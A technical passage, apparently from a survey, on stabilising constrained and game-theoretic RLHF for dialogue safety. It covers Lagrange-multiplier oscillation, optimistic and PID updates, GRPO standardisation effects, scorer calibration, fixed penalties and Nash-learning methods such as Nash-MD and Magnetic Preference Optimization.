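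Safe RLHF updates the logarithm of λ, so the effective step size changes during training. For small updates, λ changes by about α · λ² times the excess cost. With α = 0.01, the effective step size is 0.01 when λ is 1 and 1 when λ is 10. A run can therefore look stable for a long time and begin to oscillate only after λ has grown.

Delay adds to the problem, because real training measures the cost with a moving average and changes the policy gradually. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the multiplier then lags behind the policy, penalising too little while harm is rising and too much after it has fallen, so the policy alternates between breaking the limit and being too cautious.

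The repair starts from the *augmented Lagrangian*, which adds a penalty proportional to the square of the constraint violation. In its simplest form, the policy's objective subtracts λ times the excess cost and ρ/2 times the square of that excess, and λ then changes by ρ times the remaining excess. The squared term affects the policy immediately, so it removes most of the excess before λ changes. In the example, with ρ = 3, λ goes from 0 to 0.26, 0.32 and 0.34. With the same step size, the ordinary update never settles.

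Zhang and colleagues need this stability for a harder problem, in which each state an agent can reach has its own limit. Instead of using a single λ, they train a network to produce a multiplier for each state. They found that ordinary updates oscillate even more with this network. It can also spread a penalty from a dangerous state to safe ones nearby, and lose penalties for hazards the agent has stopped visiting. They therefore train the network to match a target value, λ plus ρ times the current violation, instead of moving its weights along the gradient.

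This work concerns general reinforcement learning and doesn't test dialogue safety. The equivalent for a chatbot would be a multiplier for each prompt, so that a safe answer to one prompt could not offset a harmful answer to another. The first of the two network errors would then be a serious risk, because a penalty learned on questions about heroin could spread to questions about an ordinary painkiller with a similar name.

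### When policy and multiplier circle each other

Most constrained training moves the policy and the multiplier a little at a time, and this allows a different kind of oscillation. The two-player game from the first section shows it in its purest form. If the policy gives answer A with probability p and otherwise B, and there is no KL penalty, the payoff is

1.5 − 2(p − ½)(λ − ½)

This payoff is *bilinear*, meaning that it is a straight line in p when λ is fixed and a straight line in λ when p is fixed. Li and colleagues use the general bilinear problem to show how ordinary updates fail. Its simplest version has a payoff of x · y, where one player picks x to maximise it and the other picks y to minimise it. The saddle point is x = y = 0. If both players follow their gradients at once, the updates are

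x_new = x + αy and y_new = y − αx

From (1, 0) with α = 0.5, the players move to (1, −0.5), (0.75, −1), (0.25, −1.38) and (−0.44, −1.5), circling the saddle point and drifting outwards. Each step multiplies the squared distance from the saddle point by 1 + α², so a smaller α slows the drift but can't stop it.

Under suitable conditions, theory still guarantees that the average of all the positions on such a path approaches the saddle point, because positions on opposite sides cancel. *Last-iterate convergence* is the stronger property that the final position approaches it too. A developer deploys the final checkpoint, so a guarantee about the average is of little use. To use the average policy, the developer would have to keep every checkpoint and pick one at random for each answer, and some of those checkpoints would be over the budget. Averaging the networks' weights gives a different policy,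 which the guarantee doesn't cover. Preference games raise the same issue, since their two policies can also cycle.

The bilinear example exaggerates the danger for RLHF because it leaves out the KL penalty, which damps the circling. A local calculation for small, simultaneous natural-gradient steps shows that the circling dies away if the multiplier's step size is below β/Var(c), half the limit for a policy that jumps straight to its best response. This limit is zero when β = 0, which is why no step size works in the bilinear problem. Any positive β allows some step size to work locally, but it may be very small.

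**Optimistic updates.** Li and colleagues propose an *optimistic primal-dual* method, in which each player responds to a prediction of the other's next move. In the bilinear example, the simplest optimistic rule replaces the current gradient g_t with 2g_t − g_(t−1), which assumes that the latest change in the gradient will happen again. It turns an outward spiral into an inward one:

| Distance from the saddle point (α = 0.5) | Start | Step 2 | Step 4 | Step 6 | Step 8 | Step 10 |
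|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary updates | 1 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.95 | 2.44 | 3.05 |
| Optimistic updates | 1 | 1.12 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The full method keeps an actual and a predicted version of both the policy and the multiplier. Each round has four updates:

1. Predict the policy: starting from the actual policy, take a step that improves reward minus priced cost, using the last predicted multiplier as the price.
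2. Predict the multiplier: starting from the actual multiplier, move it by the average cost of the last predicted policy.
3. Update the actual policy: go back to the actual policy and take the step again, this time with the new predicted multiplier.
4. Update the actual multiplier: go back to the actual multiplier and move it by the average cost of the new predicted policy.

Both policy steps also carry an extra KL charge for moving away from the current actual policy, which limits their size.

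Li and colleagues prove last-iterate convergence for policies that can be any probability distribution. They assume that some policy stays strictly inside every limit, that all scores are bounded, and that the reference policy gives every possible response a probability of at least p_min. With suitable step sizes, the actual policy π_t and multiplier λ_t after t rounds then satisfy

KL(π\* ‖ π_t) + (λ\* − λ_t)² ≤ C · ρ^(t−1)

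where C is a constant and ρ is between 0 and 1. The distance from the saddle point shrinks by at least a fixed proportion in every round. The result holds even though the payoff is only a straight line in λ, so the multiplier has no friction of its own.

For neural networks the guarantee is weaker. Li and colleagues assume that small changes in the weights cause only limited changes in the policy, and they allow for errors from sampling and approximation in each update. The bound then gains a second term,

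2(1 − ρ^t) / (1 − ρ) · gap

and training is guaranteed only to reach a neighbourhood of the best policy that the network can represent. If ρ is 0.99, the factor in front of the gap approaches 200. The gap also depends on p_min, which is minute for text: a 100-token answer has a probability below 10⁻³⁰ even if every token has a probability of one half. The theorem explains why optimism should help a language model, but it says little about how close to the budget a real training run would finish.

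Their first experiment has one prompt and two answers, with rewards of 1 and 0. The constraint allows the rewarded answer at most 30 percent of the time. The reference policy already gives it 30 percent of the time, so it is also the best policy. With β = 0.05 and both step sizes at 0.6, optimistic training converged and standard training kept oscillating. The local calculation predicts this oscillation. The constraint score has a variance of 0.21, so the step-size limit for simultaneous updates is 0.05/0.21, or about 0.24, and the step used was 2.5 times that. A step of 0.2 should have let standard training converge too, though slowly.

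In the second experiment, which concerns dialogue safety, Li and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B with PPO on about 27,000 prompts from the Safe RLHF data, using the released reward and cost models, and held back about 3,000 for testing. They applied the optimistic correction only to the multiplier. To push standard training into its unstable range, they chose a high learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a large multiplier step of 0.5, compared with a step of 0.01 in the first round of Safe RLHF. Their plots show optimistic training ending within the safety constraint with a competitive reward, while standard training became less safe. The optimistic model scored better on both reward and safety on the test prompts.

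That is good evidence that optimism makes training more tolerant of a badly chosen step. The experiment didn't include standard training with a well-chosen step, so it doesn't show whether optimism beats that. The reward and cost models that guided training also produced the test scores, so an independent judge might have measured a different gap.

**PID control.** An older remedy treats λ as the setting of a controller, like the valve of a heating system. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel brought it to constrained reinforcement learning in 2020. A PID controller combines three terms:

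λ = K_P · (current excess) + K_I · (sum of all past excesses) + K_D · (latest change in the excess)

It then replaces any negative result with zero. The ordinary multiplier update uses only the middle, *integral* term, so after a long period of violations λ stays high until enough safe answers have cancelled the accumulated sum. The first, *proportional* term makes λ rise and fall immediately with the current excess, which damps the circling. The third, *derivative* term responds to whether the cost is rising or falling.

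PID control and optimism are closely related. Over a run, the corrected gradients 2g_t − g_(t−1) add up to the sum of all gradients plus the latest gradient once more, which is an integral term and a proportional term with equal weights. A developer who already has a PID controller can therefore get much the same effect by changing its settings. Li and colleagues apply the correction to log λ, so in their experiment the equivalence holds for log λ.

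Neither remedy fixes a step that is too large when the policy responds fully to each change in λ. In the three-response example, the optimistic correction lowers the largest safe step from 2 to about 0.67. At α = 1, the ordinary update finds λ\* almost immediately, while the optimistic one oscillates. The repair should therefore depend on the shape of the curves, with a smaller step if they jump across the target at every update and damping if they move in long waves. Zhang and colleagues are also sceptical of PID control, because it adds settings to tune, has no theoretical guarantee and often does no better in practice than the ordinary update.

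### When the signal is distorted

A well-behaved multiplier is still useless if it doesn't reach the policy. This can happen with GRPO, because it standardises scores within each group of answers. If a developer first combines reward and cost into r − λc and then standardises, dividing by the group's standard deviation can undo the effect of λ. A group with one each of A, B and C has these advantages:

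| λ | A (toxic fumes) | B (safe method) | C (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| 1 | −0.71 | +1.41 | −0.71 |
| 10 | −1.41 | +0.76 | +0.65 |
| 100 | −1.41 | +0.71 | +0.70 |

Raising λ from 10 to 100 adds no pressure against A and only shrinks the difference between the helpful answer and the refusal, from 0.11 to 0.01. A developer who responds to persistent harm by allowing a larger multiplier may therefore get overrefusal instead of less harm.

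Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive the general rule. After standardisation, the weight that actually applies to the standardised cost is

λ · (standard deviation of the cost) / (standard deviation of the combined score)

Dividing every score in a group by the same number doesn't change which answers the training favours. But the divisor depends on λ and differs between prompts, so changing λ also changes how much each prompt counts and how strongly the reward and every other constraint influence training.

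Girgis and colleagues repair the instability by standardising the reward and each cost separately before combining them with the multipliers, so that each standardised cost keeps the multiplier the algorithm set. They acknowledge that this doesn't reproduce the original Lagrangian exactly. Measuring costs in standard deviations gives a trivial difference in harm within one group the same weight as a grave difference in another.

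None of their tests involves dialogue safety. In a small grid world, where an agent had to avoid lava and keep its battery charged, standardising the combined score drove violations almost to zero, although the limit allowed 1 percent. In simulated driving, the multiplier for staying on the road rose nearly to its maximum, but the car still left the road too often, while its progress along the route kept improving. Standardising the scores separately raised compliance with that rule from 88.7 to 92.8 percent in ordinary scenes, still short of the 99 percent target. On school mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter model, where the constraints required answers to be correct and properly formatted, separate standardisation raised accuracy from 73.1 to 88.7 percent. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, which doesn't standardise within groups, reached 89.1 percent.

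The evidence closest to dialogue comes from *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026), in which Han trained a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model to decline harmful requests made through text and images, with a budget of 10 percent for harmful help and another of 10 percent for refusing harmless requests. On harmful prompts, the base reward is 1 − p, where p is a scorer's estimate that the answer gives harmful help. The penalty changes the score to 1 − (1 + λ)p, where λ is the multiplier, but standardising divides the score by its standard deviation, which cancels the factor 1 + λ. With standardised scores, the multiplier climbed to between 3.2 and 4.7 and harm did not fall. Removing the division also lets the multiplier take effect. The table gives the share of harmful answers to about 1,030 adversarial prompts, averaged over three training runs.

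| How training computes advantages | No budget | Budget with raw scores | Budget with calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardises the combined score | 8.9% | – | 10.2% |
| Standardises reward and cost separately | 8.9% | 7.6% | 4.8% |
| Doesn't divide by the standard deviation | 13.1% | 11.9% | 6.1% |

The last column includes a second repair, for a biased scorer. GRPO needs the scorer only to rank the answers to a prompt, but the multiplier's update depends on how the scorer's average compares with the budget. If that average is too high by b and the multiplier settles, the true rate will be the budget minus b.

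In the wasps' nest example, if the cost model scored every answer 0.5 too high, training would hold the true average cost at −0.5 instead of 0. λ would settle at 0.89, and refusals would rise from 13 to 20 percent. If the scores were 1.5 too high, no policy could appear to meet the budget, and λ would climb to its cap. If they were 0.5 too low, the unconstrained policy would appear to meet the budget, and λ would stay at zero.

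Han produced all three outcomes in real training by stretching one scorer's probabilities without changing their order. Inflated scores sent both multipliers to their cap of 10, and deflated scores switched the constraints off and left harm at 12.2 percent. In the main experiment, the scorer, a general-purpose 4-billion-parameter model, overestimated refusals of harmless requests by 16 percentage points, so a budget of 10 percent could not be met. The refusal multiplier rose to between 1.5 and 3.0 although the model being trained refused only about 2 percent of harmless requests, and this unnecessary penalty worked against the harm budget.

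The repair needs a few hundred labelled answers. Han used them to fit a rising step function that converts raw scores into actual rates, and applied the converted scores only in the penalty and the multiplier update. The base reward keeps the raw scores because the step function would give many different answers the same score. In a test with another scorer, harm was 7.0 percent with converted scores everywhere and 5.7 percent with converted scores only in the penalty and the multiplier update.

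The fall in harm from 8.9 to 4.8 percent is substantial and appeared in all three runs. Refusals of harmless requests rose slightly, from 1.3 to 4.0 percent on a held-out set of 100, but stayed at or below 2 percent on a larger set of 400. Instructing the untrained model in a system prompt to decline harmful requests achieved nearly the same harm rate, 5.0 percent, but the model then refused 25 percent of the 100 harmless requests. The model is small, training lasted only 80 steps, and Han tested no text-only conversations. But the argument about bias applies to any multiplier that depends on a scorer's average, and checking for bias before a run takes little effort.

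Safe RLHF may have such a bias. According to *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, comparisons have too much influence on its cost model. When a rater compares two safe answers, the comparison pushes up the cost of the slightly less safe one, possibly above zero. Five answers to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, and the imbalance grows with the number of answers. In a test on 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF model, the original cost model rated only 94 as safe. A replacement trained only on safe and unsafe labels rated 786 as safe, and human experts agreed on 714 of them. If that is typical, the multiplier in Safe RLHF is far too high. However, this result seems to conflict with that of Peng and colleagues, whose cost model gave 91 percent of the same model's answers a cost of zero or less. The prompts differed, but the size of the gap suggests that the cost models' scales or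 thresholds did too, so developers should check the cost model on their own prompts before replacing it.

### Fixing or capping the multiplier

Since a moving multiplier causes so much trouble, some researchers stop it from moving. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* trains on

maximise E[r] − λ · max(E[c] − b, 0)

with a constant λ, plus the usual KL penalty. This differs from training on r − λc with a fixed weight, because the penalty disappears once the average cost is within the budget b. In the wasps' nest example, every λ of 0.343 or more leads to exactly the constrained optimum. The developer needs only a weight that is large enough, which is much easier to find than the right one.

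The paper proves that, leaving out the KL penalty, the best policy for this objective earns at least as much reward as the constrained optimum and exceeds the budget by at most ε if

λ ≥ R_max / ε

where R_max is the largest possible size of a reward. With rewards up to 2 and a tolerance of 0.1, that means λ = 20. (If rewards can also be negative, the argument needs twice that.) In practice, the researchers chose a value by trying several, so the method doesn't remove the search for a weight.

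The paper claims that no Lagrangian method can offer such a guarantee, because Lagrangian training satisfies the constraint only on average over the run. This compares a theorem about the best solution of the penalised problem with the behaviour of Lagrangian training. The saddle point of the Lagrangian problem also meets its budget, and neither result shows that training reaches the solution. Li and colleagues do prove last-iterate convergence of a Lagrangian method, at least for policies that can be any distribution.

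A fixed penalty can also oscillate. The policy trains on reward minus λ times cost when the measured average cost is over the budget, and on reward alone when it is under. With λ = 20, small errors in measuring the cost would switch a very large penalty on and off. The oscillation then occurs in the policy's updates instead of the multiplier, and only small policy steps limit it.

The dialogue-safety experiments don't show whether the new penalty helps, because the researchers changed the cost model at the same time. In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, including attempts to trick the model, the new model had a win rate of 54 percent against Safe RLHF for helpfulness and 59 percent for harmlessness, counting ties as half. On 120 unseen trick prompts, it gave 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF gave 22, as judged by the new cost model. The new cost model could account for all of the improvement,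 and the main results don't compare the stability of the two kinds of training.

Han compared fixed values of the multiplier λ with an adaptive one. In the adaptive run with a harm budget of 10 percent and Jev, a scorer built to give calibrated probabilities, λ rose to 2.0 and then settled at 1.4, and harm ended at 7.6 percent. Fixing λ at 2 gave 8.1 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Fixing it at the final value of 1.42 gave 12.0 percent, no better than having no budget. In theory, that value should have been enough once the policy reached its optimum for it, but the policy had probably not done so after only 80 steps, so the early period of higher λ mattered. This is weak evidence for adapting λ, because Han ran each fixed value only once and the adaptive method varied between 5.1 and 9.8 percent across three runs. Fixing λ at 2 also did worse with the less calibrated scorer,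 at 9.7 percent.

A third option is to let the multiplier vary up to a cap. *Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2026) formulates this as a minimax problem in which the opponent chooses a multiplier between 0 and a maximum. For a given policy, the opponent's best choice is zero if the policy is within the budget and the maximum if it isn't. Substituting these values gives the same kind of formula as the rectified penalty above, so a fixed penalty is equivalent to a game against a capped multiplier that responds instantly. In both cases, a cap below λ\* leaves the policy over its budget.

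Nguyen and Tran-Thanh avoid unstable training by not training. Their method works when a user sends a request. It takes a finite set of candidate answers, scores each for helpfulness and risk relative to a standard refusal, and solves a small linear program:

maximise average extra helpfulness, subject to average extra risk ≤ T

A solver finds the optimum directly, so no multiplier has to settle. In the wasps' nest example, the toxic answer scores 2 points higher than the refusal on both helpfulness and risk, while the safe method scores 1 point higher on helpfulness and the same on risk. With T = 0, the solver always picks the safe method. With T = 0.2, it picks the toxic answer 10 percent of the time, because T still limits average risk, although the average is now taken separately for each request.

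On a benchmark of 440 unsafe requests, each with 16 ready-made answers, the method chose a safe answer 419 times. A simpler approach used the same risk scores to discard every answer above a threshold, then took the most helpful of the rest. It chose a safe answer 338 times, even at the best threshold. Developers who can't retrain a model could use the first method as an extra safeguard, but it can only choose among the answers it receives and needs a score for each one.

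It also has the problem of a distorted signal. When answers lie close to the risk limit, a tiny change in a score can change which answer is chosen, so Nguyen and Tran-Thanh use a smoothed version of the limit for noisy scores. In their main tests, each model scored its own candidate answers. With the smallest, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the method picked answers that complied with the unsafe request 41.5 percent of the time, compared with 22.0 percent for the best competing method. Better risk scores from a separate safety model corrected this without changing the selection rule.

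## Training towards a Nash equilibrium of preferences

Constrained training depends on scores, and much of its instability comes from their scale or bias. *Nash learning from human feedback* (Munos et al.) uses comparisons throughout instead. It trains a *preference model*, which estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer the first of two responses to a prompt. It then searches for a policy whose responses no other policy can beat more than half the time.

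Developers can build a preference model by prompting an existing language model to choose between two answers and then fine-tuning it on human comparisons. Munos and colleagues expect a preference model to stay useful for longer than a reward model. A reward score reflects how a response compared with the others in the training data, so the right scores change once a new policy produces different responses, while the probability that people prefer one particular answer to another stays the same. In practice, a preference model is still less accurate on kinds of answers that are rare in its data.

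### The game and its equilibrium

Suppose raters comparing the wasps' nest answers prefer A (toxic fumes) to B (the safe method) 60 percent of the time, B to C (the refusal) 70 percent, and C to A 80 percent. Such a cycle could arise if each pairing draws attention to something different. Raters might prefer A to B because it looks quicker, but prefer C to A because the fumes stand out next to a refusal.

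A reward model gives each response a single score, so it cannot represent the cycle. If raters compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are equal for B and C and 0.41 lower for A. A policy that maximised these scores would never give A, but the scores would not favour the safe method over a refusal, although 70 percent of raters do.

In the preference game, two policies π and π′ answer the same prompt, and π receives P(π ≻ π′), the probability that raters prefer its answer. Each of the answers A, B and C loses to one of the others more than half the time, so the equilibrium policy mixes them with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. Against this mixture, each answer wins half the time. For example, A wins with probability 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/6 = 0.5.

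Munos and colleagues add the usual KL penalty for both players:

payoff to π = P(π ≻ π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

Against a fixed opponent, the best reply has the same form as the solution of ordinary RLHF, with a win rate in place of the reward:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π′) / β) / Z

Z again rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. An equilibrium policy is the best reply to itself. With β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the cycle's equilibrium becomes 24 percent A, 48 percent B and 28 percent C. Win rates range only from 0 to 1, so the same β restrains a policy much more here than with rewards that differ by several points.

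The regularised game has exactly one equilibrium. If π₁ and π₂ were both equilibrium policies, both would be best replies to π₁, because equilibrium strategies in a constant-sum game are interchangeable. But the formula above gives only one best reply to π₁, so π₁ and π₂ must be the same. Without the penalty, there can be many equilibria. For example, if raters judged the three answers by safety alone, B and C would tie, and always refusing and always giving the safe method would both be equilibria.

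### Nash-MD step by step

A policy that simply trains against itself can circle the equilibrium, much as a policy and a multiplier can. Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues propose, prevents this by changing the opponent. (MD stands for mirror descent, a way of taking steps that limits how far each one moves the policy.) With step size η, each round goes as follows:

1. Build an opponent by blending the current policy with the reference policy. Each answer gets the weight π_t^(1−ηβ) · π_ref^(ηβ), rescaled to add up to 1.
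2. Work out how often each possible answer beats this opponent.
3. Multiply the opponent's probability for each answer by exp(η × win rate) and rescale. The result is the next policy.

In the cycle, with β = 0.1 and η = 1, the first round starts from equal probabilities. A beats the opponent 43 percent of the time, and B and C each beat it 53 percent of the time. The policy moves to 31 percent A and 34 percent each for B and C, and then to 29, 36 and 35 percent. With a constant step it ends about one percentage point away from the equilibrium, which is why the convergence theorem uses steps that shrink over time. With η = 2/(β(t + 2)) in round t, the theorem guarantees that after T rounds

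KL(π\* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / (β²(T + 1))

This bound covers the last iterate and, unlike the one that Li and colleagues prove for optimistic constrained training, doesn't get worse when the reference policy gives some answers a very small probability. It is still very loose, because with β = 0.1 it guarantees a KL divergence of 0.01 only after about 80,000 rounds. The proof also applies only when the policy can represent any probability distribution.

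For a language model, nobody can list every answer. The practical version samples one answer from the policy and one from the opponent, scores the pair with the preference model, and runs a policy-gradient update with the reward

P(y ≻ y′) − ½ − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The reference policy's share of the opponent can be set from 0, where the policy plays itself, to 1, where it plays only the reference policy. Munos and colleagues compared values in between on a summarisation task, with the large language model PaLM 2 as judge. Shares from 0.125 to 0.375 did best. The policy trained with a share of 0.125 beat pure self-play in 59 percent of comparisons and the policy trained only against the reference in 84 percent. It also beat an ordinary RLHF model in 60 percent, but Munos and colleagues caution that this comparison isn't fair, because one method used a preference model and the other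 a reward model, and the two may differ in quality.

### Moving the anchor or adding a second one

Later methods keep the same game but change how training approaches the equilibrium. They differ most in how they handle the *anchor*, the policy that the KL penalty keeps the trained policy close to.

| Method | Opponent | Anchor | Equilibrium it aims for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Blend of current policy and reference | Fixed reference | With KL penalty |
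| Magnetic Preference Optimization | Recent copy of the policy | The same recent copy | Without KL penalty |
| Nash Prox | The policy itself | Fixed reference and a slowly moving average of the policy | With KL penalty |

The KL penalty moves the equilibrium away from the one that people's preferences alone would produce. In the cycle, it changes the equilibrium from 33/50/17 to 24/48/28. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) removes this distortion by solving a series of regularised games. The method trains the policy until it is near the equilibrium of one game, then uses that policy as the reference for the next. Each solution is closer to an equilibrium of the game without a penalty. Once the policy stops changing, it matches its reference, so the penalty is zero.

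Wang and colleagues claim linear last-iterate convergence, meaning that the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at every update. That rate holds within each regularised game if the step size is small enough. Their main theorem proves convergence over the series of games but gives no rate. In practice, they replace the reference after a fixed number of updates, since nobody can tell when a language model has reached an equilibrium.

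They tested the method on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using prompts from the Safe RLHF data and from Anthropic's harmlessness data. They scored the results with the cost model of Dai and colleagues, which they did not use in training.

| Model | Mean cost, Safe RLHF prompts | Mean cost, Anthropic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 6.37 | 11.33 |
| After round 1 | −3.76 | 4.93 |
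| After round 2 | −8.96 | −0.87 |
| After round 3 | −11.38 | −3.86 |
| Same amount of data, no self-play | −4.18 | 6.41 |

GPT-4o preferred the final model in 79.5 percent of comparisons with the original, and the original in 9.6 percent. Self-play helped, and Wang and colleagues argue that without it the policy learns to beat one particular opponent. Keeping the reference fixed also gave worse results.

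The experiment provides weaker evidence on the balance between helpfulness and safety. All the training prompts came from safety datasets, GPT-4o had instructions to put harmlessness first, and the experiment didn't test for overrefusal, so a model that had learned to refuse more could have produced similar figures. The experiment also didn't include a model trained with a Lagrange multiplier for comparison. As with Safe RLHF, a low mean cost doesn't show how many answers were harmful.

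Four rounds of training raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average score on six general-ability benchmarks from 33.2 to 34.0. The method also beat PPO and repeated DPO on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark built partly from real user queries.

In theory, it makes no difference whether the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss or part of the reward. But when Wang and colleagues put the penalty in the reward, the mean cost on the Safe RLHF prompts reached only −4.81 after three rounds. They also used a different penalty strength in that run, so the placement may not explain the whole gap.

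**Nash Prox.** *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) studies training that adjusts a model's weights instead of setting each answer's probability directly. It first shows that plain self-play is equivalent to Online IPO, a relative of DPO that collects new comparisons during training. The paper can guarantee that self-play converges only if β is large enough.

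Training is difficult because each update to the policy also changes its opponent, and with a small β the best reply can change far more than the policy did. If one answer's win rate rises by 5 percentage points relative to another's, the best reply's odds of giving the first answer rather than the second rise by a factor of 1.6 when β = 0.1 and by a factor of 148 when β = 0.01. Tiapkin and colleagues don't know whether the minimum β is a real requirement or a weakness of the proof, but in their small experiments, self-play with a small β did not improve steadily.

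Their remedy adds a second KL penalty, of strength β_target, for moving away from a recent version of the policy. In one experiment β_target was ten times β, which made each step behave as if the total penalty were eleven times as strong. The added penalty doesn't change the equilibrium, because the recent version and the policy are identical there and only the original penalty remains.

Tiapkin and colleagues prove that training with this second anchor has last-iterate convergence, with high probability, for any β up to 1. The proof requires batches that grow during training. It also requires a regularity condition that they verify for simple policies and one special class of larger ones, so the proof doesn't cover ordinary language models. The practical algorithm, Nash Prox, uses a moving average of the policy's weights as the second anchor.

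Tiapkin and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model and used a 27-billion-parameter one as judge. Nash Prox won 56.3 percent of comparisons with Online IPO and 53.4 percent with Online DPO. These gains are modest but larger than the margin of error of 1.7 points. Online DPO also won 52.8 percent of comparisons with Online IPO, although it isn't designed to solve a preference game and had diverged in an artificial game with cyclic preferences. Cycles may therefore have mattered little in the language-model data. Nash-MD is missing from the comparison because sampling from its blended opponent was too slow, at an estimated 1,000 GPU-hours for each configuration. None of the language-model tests measured safety.

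### When one policy answers second

In all these games, both policies answer without seeing the other's reply. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, a method by Pásztor and colleagues, lets a follower see the leader's answer before giving its own. In the cycle, a follower would reply to A with C, to B with A and to C with B, so the leader would win 20 percent of the time with A, 40 percent with B and 30 percent with C. Without a KL penalty, the leader would therefore always choose B, which is safe, instead of mixing answers. But if raters preferred C to A only 55 percent of the time, A would win 45 percent of the time, more than B or C, and the leader would always give this harmful answer.

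Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, prove that leader-follower games of this type have an equilibrium. With a KL penalty on each player, the equilibrium is unique and has an exact formula, and their algorithm approaches it at a linear rate when policies can be any distribution. Their own game has a different purpose, which is to find disputed pairs of answers that developers can send to human raters. The follower looks for answers on which several preference models disagree, and the leader tries to give answers that leave little room for disagreement. In small experiments with an artificial rater, this training produced a larger share of comparisons that the preference models got wrong, which exposed those errors for correction.

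### A fixed weight that nobody chose

Safety enters the game only through the raters' preferences. To see how much it counts, suppose a share w of the judgements in the wasps' nest example concern helpfulness and follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities for r. The rest concern safety: a safe answer beats a harmful one 95 percent of the time, and two safe answers tie. Then

P(A ≻ B) = 0.73w + 0.05(1 − w)

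The share of raters who prefer A to B reaches 50 percent at w ≈ 0.66. When w is between zero and that point, B beats both alternatives, so without a KL penalty the only equilibrium is always to answer B. Above that point, A beats both, and the only equilibrium is always to answer A. Raising w from 0.65 to 0.67 increases the share of raters who prefer A to B from 49.3 to 50.6 percent, and the share of harmful answers from 0 to 100 percent.

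So w acts as a fixed weight. Explicit fixed weighting also produces an abrupt switch, since the policy that maximises r − νc without a KL penalty changes from A to B at ν = 0.5. But a developer chooses ν and therefore knows its value, whereas w depends on the instructions to raters, the kinds of prompts and the mix of datasets, and may vary by topic. Wang and colleagues, for instance, trained their preference model on a mixture of public datasets, so the composition of that mixture determined how much safety counted.

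With a KL penalty, the equilibrium shifts gradually as w changes, rather than abruptly. The table gives the equilibrium shares of A, B and C for two values of w, when all three have the same probability under the reference policy.

| β | w = 0.6 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 / 35 / 31 | 35 / 35 / 30 |
| 0.1 | 32 / 52 / 15 | 49 / 40 / 11 |
| 0.01 | 2 / 98 / 0 | 94 / 6 / 0 |
| 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |

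With a strong penalty, the result depends less on w and more on the reference policy, and in this example the trained policy keeps many of the reference policy's harmful answers and refusals. With β = 0.1 and w = 0.7, the mean cost is −0.01, which happens to meet the budget of zero. The budget is not part of the game, so the developer would discover this only by measuring the cost after training.

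Munos and colleagues mention that the penalty can be used for safety by choosing a reference policy already known to be safe. Suppose that policy gives A only 2 percent of the time and splits the rest equally between B and C. With w = 0.7 and β = 0.1, the equilibrium is a good one, with 4 percent A, 80 percent B and 16 percent C. With β = 0.01, the share of A rises to 37 percent, so the safe reference policy protects against A only while the penalty is strong.

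Magnetic Preference Optimization lacks that protection because it is designed to update its reference between games. Starting from equal probabilities with w = 0.7 and β = 0.1, the harmful share rises from 49 percent in the first game to 60 percent in the second and 67 percent in the third, and approaches 100 percent with further games. If w is 0.6, repeated games remove the harmful answer instead. Developers who use this method therefore need to trust their preference data more than those who use Nash-MD or Nash Prox, which keep the original reference.

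### A cycle resolved without a limit on harm

The cycle avoids the all-or-nothing outcome but leaves harm just as uncontrolled. The unregularised equilibrium gives the toxic answer a third of the time. Its mean cost of −0.33 would meet a budget of zero, but its rate of harmful answers would be far over a 5 percent limit.

A's share also depends on the wrong comparison, because each answer's probability is proportional to how far the comparison between the *other two* is from 50 percent. For A, this is B's lead over C, which is 20 points out of a total of 60. If raters came to value the safe method more and preferred it to a refusal 95 percent of the time instead of 70, the equilibrium would change to 53 percent A, 35 percent B and 12 percent C, so safe and helpful answers would become less common. This happens because C is the only answer that beats A, and C appears less often when B's lead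 over it grows.

Training on the reward model that did not capture the cycle would have avoided A altogether, but that model scored the safe method and the refusal equally. Representing preferences more faithfully does not necessarily limit harm.

### What a different payoff could change

If raw win rates give such results, a developer might try another payoff. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, analyse games in which the payoff is Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) for some function Ψ. They leave out the KL penalty, assume that no two different answers tie, and ask which functions guarantee three properties.

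**Choosing the majority winner.** A *Condorcet winner* is an answer that beats every other answer in more than half of comparisons. The game always selects this answer alone if and only if every losing comparison has a lower payoff than a tie and every winning one has at least the payoff of a tie. The size of the payoffs doesn't otherwise matter. Errors in the preference model therefore do no damage as long as they leave each probability on the correct side of 50 percent. However, no choice of Ψ with this property can smooth the abrupt switch at w ≈ 0.66, because B is the Condorcet winner below that point and A is the winner above it. Labels are therefore most useful for close comparisons between a harmful answer and a safe one, and the search method of Formenti and colleagues could help find those where a preference model predicts the wrong winner.

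**Staying among the best answers.** When preferences form a cycle, no Condorcet winner exists. The *Smith set* is the smallest group of answers that all beat every answer outside it. For payoffs that don't jump at 50 percent, the equilibrium stays inside this group exactly when losing comparisons pay less than a tie and

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½) for every probability t

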